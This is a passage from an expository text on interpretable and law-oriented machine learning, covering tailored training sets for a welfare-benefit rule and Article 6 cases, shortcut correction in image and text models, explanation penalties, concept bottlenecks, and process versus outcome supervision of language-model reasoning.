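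## Changing the training examples so that the rule must be learned

Dedicated tests show which conditions a network has failed to learn. Giving it more training cases of the same kind helps only a little, so Bench-Capon, and later Steging and colleagues, changed the kind of case instead. In their work on Article 6, Steging and colleagues add this repair to their three-step test, which gives the following cycle:

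1. Test the network on ordinary cases and on a dedicated set for each chosen condition.
2. If some conditions are weak, generate a *tailored training set*. Half of its cases satisfy every condition, and each of the others fails exactly one.
3. Train the network again on the new set.
4. Repeat the tests, using the same test sets as before.

The tailored training set for the welfare benefit is type B data, which spreads the failures equally over all six conditions instead of concentrating them on age and distance, the two that the tests had shown to be weak.

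### Removing the redundancy

A network trained on type A data can ignore the age condition because almost everyone who is too young also fails some other condition. With the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, a type A set of 2,400 cases contains on average one or two applicants whose age is the only reason for refusal, while a type B set of the same size contains 200. A network that ignores age has no other grounds for refusing those 200, so it gets them all wrong, which is 8 per cent of its training cases. Training therefore keeps correcting the network until age affects its decisions.

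The table shows how many such cases each training set contains, and how well networks with one hidden layer performed in Steging and colleagues' experiments after training on it. The first two rows are calculated from how the program generates applicants.

| | Type A, 2,400 cases | Type A, 50,000 cases | Type B, 2,400 cases | Type B, 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused for age alone | 1.4 | 29 | 200 | 4,167 |
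| Refused for distance alone | 1.1 | 22 | 200 | 4,167 |
| Accuracy, age and sex | 52.14% | 60.22% | 86.4% | 98.51% |
| Accuracy, patient type and distance | 50.05% | 64.44% | 85.77% | 97.17% |
| Accuracy, type B cases | 72.39% | 80.98% | 90.51% | 98.53% |
| Accuracy, ordinary (type A) cases | 98.97% | 99.80% | 96.13% | 99.64% |

The networks learned far more about age and distance from the 2,400 type B cases than from 50,000 type A cases. The type B set has about seven times as many applicants refused for age alone and nine times as many refused for distance alone, so the number of informative cases seems to matter more than the size of the set.

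Results on the simplified benefit support this explanation. Its two conditions leave little redundancy to remove, and training on type B data raised the two-layer networks' distance score only from 98.14 to 99.09 per cent.

Some of the improvement may come from the dedicated tests' resemblance to the new training cases, since both contain applicants for whom a single condition is in doubt. But the networks trained on 50,000 type B cases also did well on type A cases, which they had not trained on. A network that had only adapted to one kind of applicant would probably have done worse on those cases.

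### Where the learned thresholds fall

Bench-Capon had tried the same repair in 1993. His network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent on the new training data. The other two networks learned the data, and their accuracy on type B test cases rose from 72.25 to 97.91 per cent and from 76.67 to 98.08 per cent. On ordinary cases, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25 per cent both before and after retraining, although the rule it applied had changed a great deal.

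Before the repair, that network had approved payments to applicants of any age. In Bench-Capon's plot of the retrained network's output, payments start at 45 for women and 50 for men. The five-year difference between the sexes is right, but both thresholds are 15 years too low. The network now also responds to distance. Its response is almost exact for in-patients, but it starts accepting out-patients at about 40 miles instead of 50.

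These thresholds are so far off partly because few training cases contradict them. If the ages of the refused applicants are spread evenly, only about 48 of the 2,400 cases are women aged 45 to 59 or men aged 50 to 64 who fail on age alone. A network that gets all of them wrong has an error rate of only 2 per cent from these cases, about the same as the error that remained on type B cases. Bench-Capon concluded that a network is more likely to learn a condition if more of the training cases lie on its boundary. A developer who wanted an exact age threshold could therefore add many applicants aged 59, 60, 64 and 65 instead of drawing ages at random.

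More data also moved the thresholds. In the 2021 replication, the average output of the three-layer networks switched at 60 for women and 65 for men after training on 50,000 type B cases.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

With 2,400 training cases, the repair lowered ordinary accuracy from 98.97 to 96.13 per cent, so the networks made nearly four times as many mistakes on type A cases. Steging and colleagues don't say whether the new mistakes were wrong payments or wrong refusals. Many were probably wrong refusals, because the ineligible applicants in type A data fail about four conditions each and should be easy to refuse. If so, the repair replaced some wrong payments with wrong refusals, and an office might consider those worse.

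Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on who applies. Suppose a share q of the cases comes from the type B mix and the rest from the type A mix. The networks trained on type A and type B data then have these error rates, in per cent:

type A training: 1.03(1 − q) + 27.61q

type B training: 3.87(1 − q) + 9.49q

The two error rates are equal when q, the share of cases from the type B mix, is about 0.14. Above that, the repaired networks make fewer mistakes overall. Bench-Capon argues that people with no chance of a benefit seldom claim it, which suggests that the real share could easily be higher. With 50,000 training cases, the repair barely lowers ordinary accuracy, from 99.80 to 99.64 per cent.

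### The right to a fair trial

Steging and colleagues then tried the fix on a larger rule from real law, the Article 6 framework that legal experts had helped to build. Their program generated 5,000 artificial cases, each with answers to the framework's 32 yes-or-no questions and a verdict. The verdict depended on whether all five issues in the framework were satisfied. In cases where they were not, often several issues failed at once, but in the tailored set exactly one did.

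In the dedicated set for an issue, that issue's factors have random values. Two of the issues hold only if three factors are all true, so accuracy on their sets would have a base rate of 87.5 per cent. The researchers therefore used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which they later applied to the witness puzzles as well. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong "yes" and "no" answers. Then

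MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The MCC is 1 for a perfect network, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a network that is always wrong. If a network always gives the same answer, the formula becomes 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Suppose a test has 16 cases, of which 2 should be "yes", and the network finds only one of them but gets every "no" right. Its accuracy is 15/16, or 94 per cent, but its MCC is 14/√420, or 0.68.

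The table gives the averages over 100 repetitions, multiplied by 100.

| Test set | Original training | Tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The networks had already learned issues 1, 2 and 4, which depend on one or three factors each. On issues 3 and 5, the most complex, tailored training closed about four-fifths of the gap between the networks' scores and 100. It also slightly improved the score on ordinary cases, so the method does not necessarily reduce ordinary accuracy, although it did in the benefit experiments.

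These networks needed much less repair than the benefit networks did. The more useful finding is how the method copes with flawed data, since a real collection of legal cases is usually small and contains mistakes and gaps. Steging and colleagues tested each problem separately:

- *Small sets.* They varied the number of training cases from 10 to 40,000. Tailored training gave better results throughout, and its advantage was greatest with small sets. More data improved the scores on the individual issues with either kind of training.
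- *Inconsistent cases.* They reversed a percentage of all the factors and left the verdicts as they were. Tailored training did better on ordinary cases while fewer than about 30 per cent of the factors were wrong, and usually did better on the separate issues up to about 40 per cent.
- *Missing facts.* They replaced a percentage of the factors with 0.5, halfway between "no" and "yes". Tailored training did better at every level until no facts were left.

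The result for inconsistent cases is encouraging because even a few reversed factors spoil the design of a tailored set. If 5 per cent of the factors are wrong, about four cases in five contain at least one error, and a case meant to fail on one issue may fail on two issues or none. But random errors are easier to learn from than systematic ones, because they tend to cancel out. The researchers acknowledge that wrong verdicts, or errors in groups of related factors, would be more realistic. For example, an old line of case law that courts have since abandoned would make many cases wrong in the same way.

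### Balancing groups in pictures and text

Researchers who work with images and text face the same redundancy, but they usually don't have a rule with separate conditions. More often, they know of one shortcut and try to find or create cases where it fails.

A standard test for this is Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, about 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and about 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, the smallest of which has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, because an average would hide failures in the small groups.

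Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network can learn the right features and still rely on the wrong ones. Their bird classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 per cent. When they replaced the image backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7 per cent, so it could recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained without backgrounds. Its last layer, which weighs the features to reach a decision, gave the background too much weight.

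They therefore kept the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated this in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*. Accuracy rose from 72.86 to 92.55 per cent on waterbirds on land, and from 91.17 to 93.53 per cent overall.

Later work reported gains even when the retraining set was as unbalanced as the original data, which suggested that retraining the last layer was itself beneficial. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using two image datasets and two text datasets. One of the text datasets contains pairs of sentences in which negation words such as "not" often occur with contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

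Hill and colleagues varied the small groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the size of the large ones. Retraining the last layer generally beat ordinary training only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data. Training the whole network on data with the same balance gave similar results. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the better mix of examples, as with type B data, and retraining the last layer is a way to use that mix that takes little compute. On the sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups were not always best.

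Some methods try to improve the balance between groups without group labels. One gives each held-out case a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the first model gave to the correct answer and γ sets how strongly the method favours cases that model got wrong. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to the extra weight it gives to small groups. It would probably do little for a benefit network trained on 2,400 type A cases, because no weighting can teach an age threshold from one or two applicants.

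### Editing cases that don't exist

Balancing is impossible if one of the groups is empty. Le and colleagues had this problem with photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their collection had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did, so a patch perfectly predicted that a lesion was benign.

They filled the empty group with *counterfactually edited* examples, which are existing cases changed in one respect. An editor can change the fact that should decide the answer, and the label with it, or change a fact that should not matter and keep the label. Both kinds of edit also work on text, as in the contrast sets described earlier. The researchers made the second kind of edit by pasting patches onto 60 malignant images for retraining and 479 for testing. The retraining data then had 60 images available for each of the four groups.

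| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.29% | 77.72% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.77% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.38% | 85.84% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.00% | 98.61% |
| Overall | 90.12% | 87.43% |

The retrained model found far more of the malignant lesions, but it also misclassified 22 per cent of the benign lesions without a patch as malignant, up from 6 per cent before retraining.

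The patch also still seems to affect the retrained model's predictions. The model recognised malignant lesions 13 points better when the image had a pasted patch than when it had none, whereas a sound model would do equally well on both, as the original model nearly did. The retrained model may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be a new shortcut because only malignant images had pasted patches. Le and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they did find other signs that the model still used the patches. Some nodes responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can change how much weight such a node gets, but it can't separate the two things the node responds to.

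Edited examples therefore help fill gaps, but the editing can leave traces. A fair test needs some unedited examples of the rare group, or examples edited in a different way. Changing a number on a benefit form leaves no such trace, which is one reason tailored training works so well there.

### If the rule is known, why train a model?

Anyone who can generate applicants that fail exactly one condition must know all six conditions, and could write a program that applies them without error. Bench-Capon acknowledged in 1993 that preparing such a training set requires knowing the conditions in advance. Steging and colleagues also concede that the framework that generated their Article 6 cases would do better than their networks on performance, rationale and explainability.

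The objection is correct for the welfare benefit, and the office should use the program. The experiments are useful in practice only if the method also works where the rule is not fully known or can't be applied directly.

In *Responsible AI*, a talk at Imperial College London, Steging (2022) gives this advice for domains without a known structure: "Test what you do know." The advice can also apply to training. Suppose an office knows the age condition but can't state the others. It can take the file of a 62-year-old woman whose claim it approved, change her age to 45 and label the new case a refusal. Nobody has to list the other conditions, because the approval shows that she met them. This works only if the original approval was correct and the changed fact affects no other condition, so it would be risky to change whether a statutory duty was broken in a case under Dutch law. The experiments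 on the benefit all started from the full rule and did not test this method.

The best evidence that partial knowledge is enough comes from a 2005 experiment, described by Steging and colleagues, with a different kind of program. This program used decided cases to learn written rules for the same benefit. When it got a case wrong, an expert explained why that applicant should have failed. After six explanations, the program's rules were very accurate, and their only fault was a slightly wrong distance threshold. The expert didn't have to write out the whole rule. The method also worked well when some cases had been wrongly decided. It is unclear whether a neural network could learn as much from so few corrections.

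Another reply is that a known rule can't be applied directly to the text of a case. The Article 6 framework needs 32 yes-or-no answers, which legal experts have to extract from the long text of a real case. A model could do that work. Steging planned to start with invented law, then move to real law with artificial cases, and finally to real court cases. The Article 6 experiments reached only the second stage, so they don't show that tailored training works on text.

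Even if it does, the office may need the model only to read the letters and can leave the decision to a program. Tailored training examples, such as pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's age, could then improve the reading. The case for letting a model decide is stronger when reading and judging are hard to separate, as with whether a trial took unreasonably long. But in these cases, a developer who changes a fact can't always be sure what the new label should be.

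## Training a model to rely on the right inputs and concepts

A training label records that an applicant qualifies, but not why. An expert often knows the reasons, for example that the applicant's savings mattered and her name didn't. Tailored training sets convey these reasons only indirectly. Developers can also build them into the training directly, either by penalising a model for responding to the wrong inputs or by making it base its decisions on concepts that a person has named.

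### A penalty on the wrong inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have an annotator mark the inputs that should not affect a decision. Training then makes this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙᵢ × gₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σ θⱼ²

- The first term is the ordinary prediction error. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k. The term grows as the model gives less probability to correct answers.
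- The second term is the new penalty. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the annotator says input i should not matter in case n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙᵢ measures how fast the model's output, here the sum of log ŷₙₖ over all answers, changes when that input changes slightly.
- The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θⱼ.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. The method doesn't require large gradients for the inputs that should matter, because a sound model's gradients for those inputs can be near zero, as with the age of the 84-year-old applicant described earlier.

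A simple example is a model with two inputs, a real condition x₁ and a shortcut x₂. In every training case, both are 1 if the answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The model calculates z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "yes" the probability ŷ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the annotator marks x₂, the penalty for each case is w₂²(1 − 2ŷ)². The table compares three choices of weights.

| | w₁ = 0, w₂ = 3 | w₁ = w₂ = 1.5 | w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0 |
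|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error per training case | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Sum of squared weights | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Penalty on x₂ per training case | 7.37 | 1.84 | 0 |
| Probability of "yes" if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Prediction error doesn't distinguish between the three models, and the standard penalty on weights favours the one that relies equally on both inputs. Only the new penalty favours the model that ignores the shortcut.

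Ross and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a random corner of each picture. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training pictures right but only 55 per cent of the test pictures. When the researchers penalised gradients inside the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as for a network that had never seen the squares.

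Developers can't choose λ₁ in the usual way, by comparing accuracy on held-out cases across several values, because the held-out cases usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the prediction error and the new penalty are about equally large. With a much higher value, their network did no better than guessing.

### Correcting explanations round by round

An annotator can only mark a shortcut that somebody has noticed. When nobody has, Ross and colleagues train a network, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another network that has to avoid those inputs. They repeat this for several rounds, and an expert can then choose among networks that use different inputs. On the digits, the second network already ignored the squares well enough to regain normal accuracy, but the last network had begun to use them again in some cases.

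They also suggested involving people during training. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the model decides a case and shows which inputs it relied on, and a person corrects the decision, the explanation or both. Suppose a network rightly pays the 62-year-old woman, but the explanation highlights her postcode. The person marks the postcode as irrelevant. The program can then include the postcode in the penalty, or copy her file with different postcodes and the same label. It then trains the network again and shows the person another case.

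This avoids marking every file in advance. But it relies on the explanation to highlight what the network actually used, and on the person to object. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly failed to object.

### Meeting the penalty with the wrong rule

The penalty measures the gradient only at the training cases, so a model can have a gradient of almost zero there and still depend on the marked input. In the two-input example, replacing w₂x₂ with 3 tanh(10x₂) gives a model that decides by the shortcut alone, as the first model in the table does. This curve is flat near −1 and 1 and rises steeply in between. Every training case lies on a flat part, so the penalty falls from 7.37 to less than 10⁻¹². For a yes-or-no fact, it matters whether the decision changes when the fact switches, and a gradient doesn't measure that.

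In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found that models trained on text do get around such penalties. In their version of the method, the training data mark the words that justify each label, and the loss penalises the model when its attributions fall on other words. The researchers trained a language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and repeated each experiment 15 times.

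One set of models was trained with a penalty on attention in the last layer. Another set had to bring the penalty close to its lowest possible value, with attention combined across all layers. The researchers then checked each model with DecompX, an attribution method that was not used in training. In the table, "match" is the percentage chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. F1 measures accuracy, taking into account both missed cases and false alarms.

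| | No penalty | Penalty on last layer | Strict penalty on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Match, DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1, film reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| F1, Yelp reviews of businesses | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

With the penalty on the last layer, the attention scores looked far more human, but DecompX showed almost no change in which words the model relied on. Training had changed the layer that the penalty measured and left the layers below working as before. The strict penalty did change what the model relied on, but accuracy fell.

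Ferreira and colleagues studied only sentiment, with one type of model, and the marked words in the training data were chosen with a heuristic. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because the marks left out words the model needed. The result for the last layer doesn't depend on how good the marks were. It shows that a developer can't confirm a penalty's effect with the attribution method the penalty uses.

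Even a penalty that works as intended prevents a model from learning only some of the possible wrong rules. For example, a benefit network can avoid the penalty by ignoring all 52 irrelevant facts and still wrongly award the benefit to women from the age of 45.

### When the expert's marks should help

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, worked out what such constraints can contribute in theory. A constraint excludes some of the models that training could produce, so fewer labelled cases are needed to choose among the rest. In simplified form, their result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

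error on new cases ≤ E + 2R + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n)

Here n is the number of labelled cases, E is the lowest error of any model that meets the constraint, and R measures how well models that roughly meet the constraint can fit random labels. A constraint lowers R, but it can raise E if the expert was wrong and the constraint excludes the best models.

In one experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny pictures that could all be classified correctly using either of two patterns, one of which involved only the four corners. When they penalised the network for relying on pixels outside the corners, it needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty.

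The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. It therefore explains why an expert's marks can make learning faster, but it doesn't show whether they remove a shortcut that works throughout that source.

An explanation also helps only if it adds information the model doesn't already have. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, gave a language model written explanations of similar past cases as extra input. On an artificial task designed so that explanations could help, accuracy rose from below 65 per cent to above 95 per cent. On three existing text datasets with human explanations, the method brought no improvement. Hase and Bansal identify six conditions for the method to work and suggest that the real data fail to meet at least one. They add that, for some tasks, a large model may already have, or be able to infer, any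 information a person could put in an explanation.

### X-rays with a misleading source

The digit experiment suited the penalty because the shortcut was in a square that an annotator could outline. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tried several methods on chest X-rays. One task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two collections. The other was to detect pneumonia, and 90 per cent of the sick patients were X-rayed from the same direction. The test data reversed both patterns.

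For each image the researchers had a region that should matter. They compared ordinary training with four ways of using it:

- the penalty from Ross and colleagues;
- GradMask, a similar penalty based on the difference between the model's scores for the two answers;
- ActDiff, which penalises the network if its internal activations change when the pixels outside the region are shuffled;
- training only on images with those outside pixels shuffled.

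AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards. "Overlap" measures how closely the pixels with the largest gradients match the correct region, and 1 is a perfect match.

| | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
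| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled pixels | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Models that predicted better did not reliably have better attributions. ActDiff improved the pneumonia model's predictions most, but its attributions overlapped slightly less with the correct region. GradMask gave the best overlap on pneumonia but predicted no better than chance.

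Ross and colleagues' penalty hardly changed the attributions, so its poor result doesn't show that correct attributions are useless. A better explanation for the weak link is that many shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. If one collection's images are slightly brighter overall, they are also brighter over the heart, and no outline can separate the brightness from the signs of disease. Viviano and colleagues similarly note that misleading features can lie inside the marked region.

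The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty using validation data in which the misleading pattern was already reversed, an advantage that most developers lack.

### Do human marks beat random ones?

Reports of success are common with text. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) describes a system that learns to select the important words and then decides from them, and reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), aligning a model's attention with the words that people had marked raised F1 from 0.82 to 0.84 on English posts and from 0.83 to 0.85 on posts that mix Hindi and English. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) reports a larger gain, with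 a hate speech detector that was 9 percentage points more accurate than BERT. But the detector was built on a different model, RoBERTa, and its training also discouraged it from encoding which group a post was about, so the gain can't all be due to the marked words.

Results across a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) trained the attention of four small language models on marked words in 14 tasks. Average performance improved in only six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model. The clearest benefit was for BERT at recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics.

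Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a control that earlier studies had left out. They trained some models to attend to random words, avoiding human-marked words where possible. This often improved performance about as much as training models to attend to the human-marked words. To find out why, the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a model could reduce its training error only by memorising. Both kinds of training slowed memorisation in much the same way. So much of the usual benefit seems to come from added noise, which makes it harder for a model to overfit a small training set.

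Human marks did better when the data contained a strong shortcut. The researchers changed the punctuation in 75 per cent of 500 film reviews, ending sentences with exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones. The table gives BERT's F1 with one version of the penalty.

| | No marks | Random words | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation matches the label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
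| Original punctuation | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Punctuation contradicts the label | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The human marks helped BERT learn far more about the words that express an opinion. But when the punctuation contradicted those words, BERT still followed the punctuation almost every time. A tester who used only reviews with their original punctuation would have concluded that the marks had largely fixed the problem. DeBERTa, a newer model, did better, though still worse than guessing. With human marks, its F1 on contradictory punctuation rose from 0.05 to 0.37, compared with 0.20 when random words were marked.

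### Reasons attached to single cases

A network trained with a penalty still follows a rule that nobody can read. *Argument-based machine learning* instead produces written rules that must contain the expert's reasons. The 2005 welfare benefit experiment used this method, and the researchers who ran the program did not know the six conditions. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) explains the method with three credit applications.

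| | Pays regularly | Rich | Hair | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Brown | no | yes | blond | approved |
| Mr Grey | no | no | grey | refused |
| Miss White | yes | no | blond | approved |

The rule "if the applicant is blond, approve" fits all three cases. Now the expert adds that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich. The program must produce at least one rule that applies to her and has being rich as a condition. The rule about blond hair doesn't meet this requirement, but "if the applicant is rich, approve" does. The program starts its search from the expert's reason and adds other conditions only if they improve the rule.

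Unlike the film-review model, this program applies the same rules it displays. But a bad rule such as "If the applicant is blond and rich, approve" can still meet the requirement, and the program may keep using blond hair to explain the decision on Miss White until the expert says that she pays regularly. Anyone who reads the rules can see the mistake and supply the missing reason.

### Deciding through named concepts

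A *concept bottleneck* gives a neural network some of the same openness. The network has two parts:

c = g(x)

ŷ = f(c)

The first part, g, turns the case x into a list of scores c for concepts that a person has named. The second part, f, uses only those scores to make the decision. For the welfare benefit, there could be six concepts, one for each condition.

The training cases then need a label for every condition as well as for the decision. This removes the redundancy that let the original networks ignore age, because the label for C₁ records whether each person has reached pensionable age. An official can also see that a low score for contributions led to a refusal, check the file, correct the score and run the second part again.

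A score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, a problem called *leakage*. Suppose the developers forget the distance condition, name only the other five, and train both parts together. The first part could give married applicants a spouse score of 0.9 when the distance is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "yes" will find the spouse score correct for every applicant. But the second part can refuse everyone with a spouse score below 0.85, and so apply the distance condition even though it isn't on the list. The model could use an applicant's postcode in the same way.

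Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part closes this channel. If accuracy then falls, the developers learn that a concept is missing. Rounding doesn't help if the first part scores a concept using a shortcut, such as inferring someone's age from their contributions, so each concept needs its own test.

The second part of a hybrid legal model is a fixed legal rule rather than a learned component. For example, a network could answer the questions in the Article 6 framework built by Collenette and colleagues, and the framework would give the verdict. The system of De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2025) derives its own explicit rules, which show how particular facts lead to a decision. They tested it on Dutch tort law and the welfare benefit, with invented case descriptions added to the data.

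With a fixed rule, the network can make mistakes only in reading the case, but that is often the hard part. The rule also can't guarantee that each of the network's answers is about the condition it is labelled with. Suppose developers train a network through the six benefit conditions but give it only the final decisions. Since C₃ ∧ C₄ is the same as C₄ ∧ C₃, the network could swap its answers about whether the applicant is married and whether she is in the UK, and still get every decision right. A woman refused because she is not the patient's wife would then receive a letter saying that she was abroad. To prevent this, the developers need at least some training cases with labels for the separate conditions.

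## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Language models write out their steps, so a developer can train them on the steps as well as on the answer. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model when its final answer is right, and *process supervision* rewards it for each right step. Training a model on the ordinary label for a benefit case, "entitled" or "not entitled", is outcome supervision.

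### One problem graded in two ways

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example of a right answer reached through faulty reasoning. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use in two days? Their model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the right answer, 12.

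The table shows how each method labels this solution and an invented one with a wrong answer.

| Solution | Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | right | right |
| The model's | "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | right | wrong |
| Invented | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | wrong | right |
| Invented | 6 + 2 = 8 masks in two days | wrong | wrong |

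Outcome supervision gives every step the same label as the final answer, so it rewards the false statement about days and penalizes the correct multiplication in the invented solution.

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict such labels, then use its scores to pick the best of several solutions or to train the model that writes them.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics problems. They trained one version of their model on its own solutions that reached the right final answer. They trained another to imitate solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because every step is an example to follow. Human raters then checked solutions with right answers for faulty steps.

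| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers, with a reward model trained on outcomes choosing the solution | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| The same reward model also used in training | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two versions got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the version trained on final answers used faulty reasoning much more often. The exact rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If both raters had to find a mistake, the rate was 7.9 per cent for the version trained on final answers and 4.8 per cent for the other. If one rater was enough, the rates were 31.7 and 18.0 per cent.

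The fourth row is surprising because its reward model learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with human labels for the steps 85 per cent of the time, more often than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In the benefit cases, however, ignoring the age condition nearly always led to a right answer.

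Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. Their reward model, trained on labelled steps, selected one of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the selected solution had the right answer 78.2 per cent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. They attribute the difference from Uesato and colleagues' earlier study to scale, since they had labels for about 75,000 solutions and the earlier study had 1,560.

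However, Lightman and colleagues judged the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Their results show that step labels help to find right answers, but not how many of those answers were reached by sound reasoning.

### A filter that keeps lucky guesses

Human solutions are expensive, so Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce its own training examples:

1. Show the model a few questions with written reasoning, and have it answer thousands more in the same way.
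2. Keep the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For the other questions, tell the model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep this reasoning too if it reaches the answer, but delete the hint.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, then repeat with the new model.

On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent. Training the same model on the answers alone gave 60.0 per cent.

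Nothing in this procedure checks the reasoning. The questions have five options, so a model with worthless reasoning still gets about one in five right. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and g the chance that an unsound attempt reaches the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, then

unsound share of the kept attempts = (1 − s)g / [s + (1 − s)g]

The starting accuracy of 36.6 per cent and a g of 0.2 imply that s is about 0.21 and that 43 per cent of the attempts kept in the first round were unsound. Zelikman and colleagues mention that simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, can raise g to about 0.3, which would make the unsound share 74 per cent. These figures are rough, but they show how little the filter may remove when the model is weak.

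Yes-or-no decisions are worse still, because a guess is right half the time. Zelikman and colleagues say that such tasks produce many poor explanations, and they leave open how to filter them out. This matters for a benefits office, whose decisions are all yes-or-no. The filter works much better on long addition, where a mistake in the working almost always makes the answer wrong.

Some of the bad reasoning that got through was circular. The model would write that the answer must have the property in the question, that its chosen option has it, and that the option is therefore correct. Sampling more varied attempts let in more right answers with bad reasoning, and training on them made the model worse.

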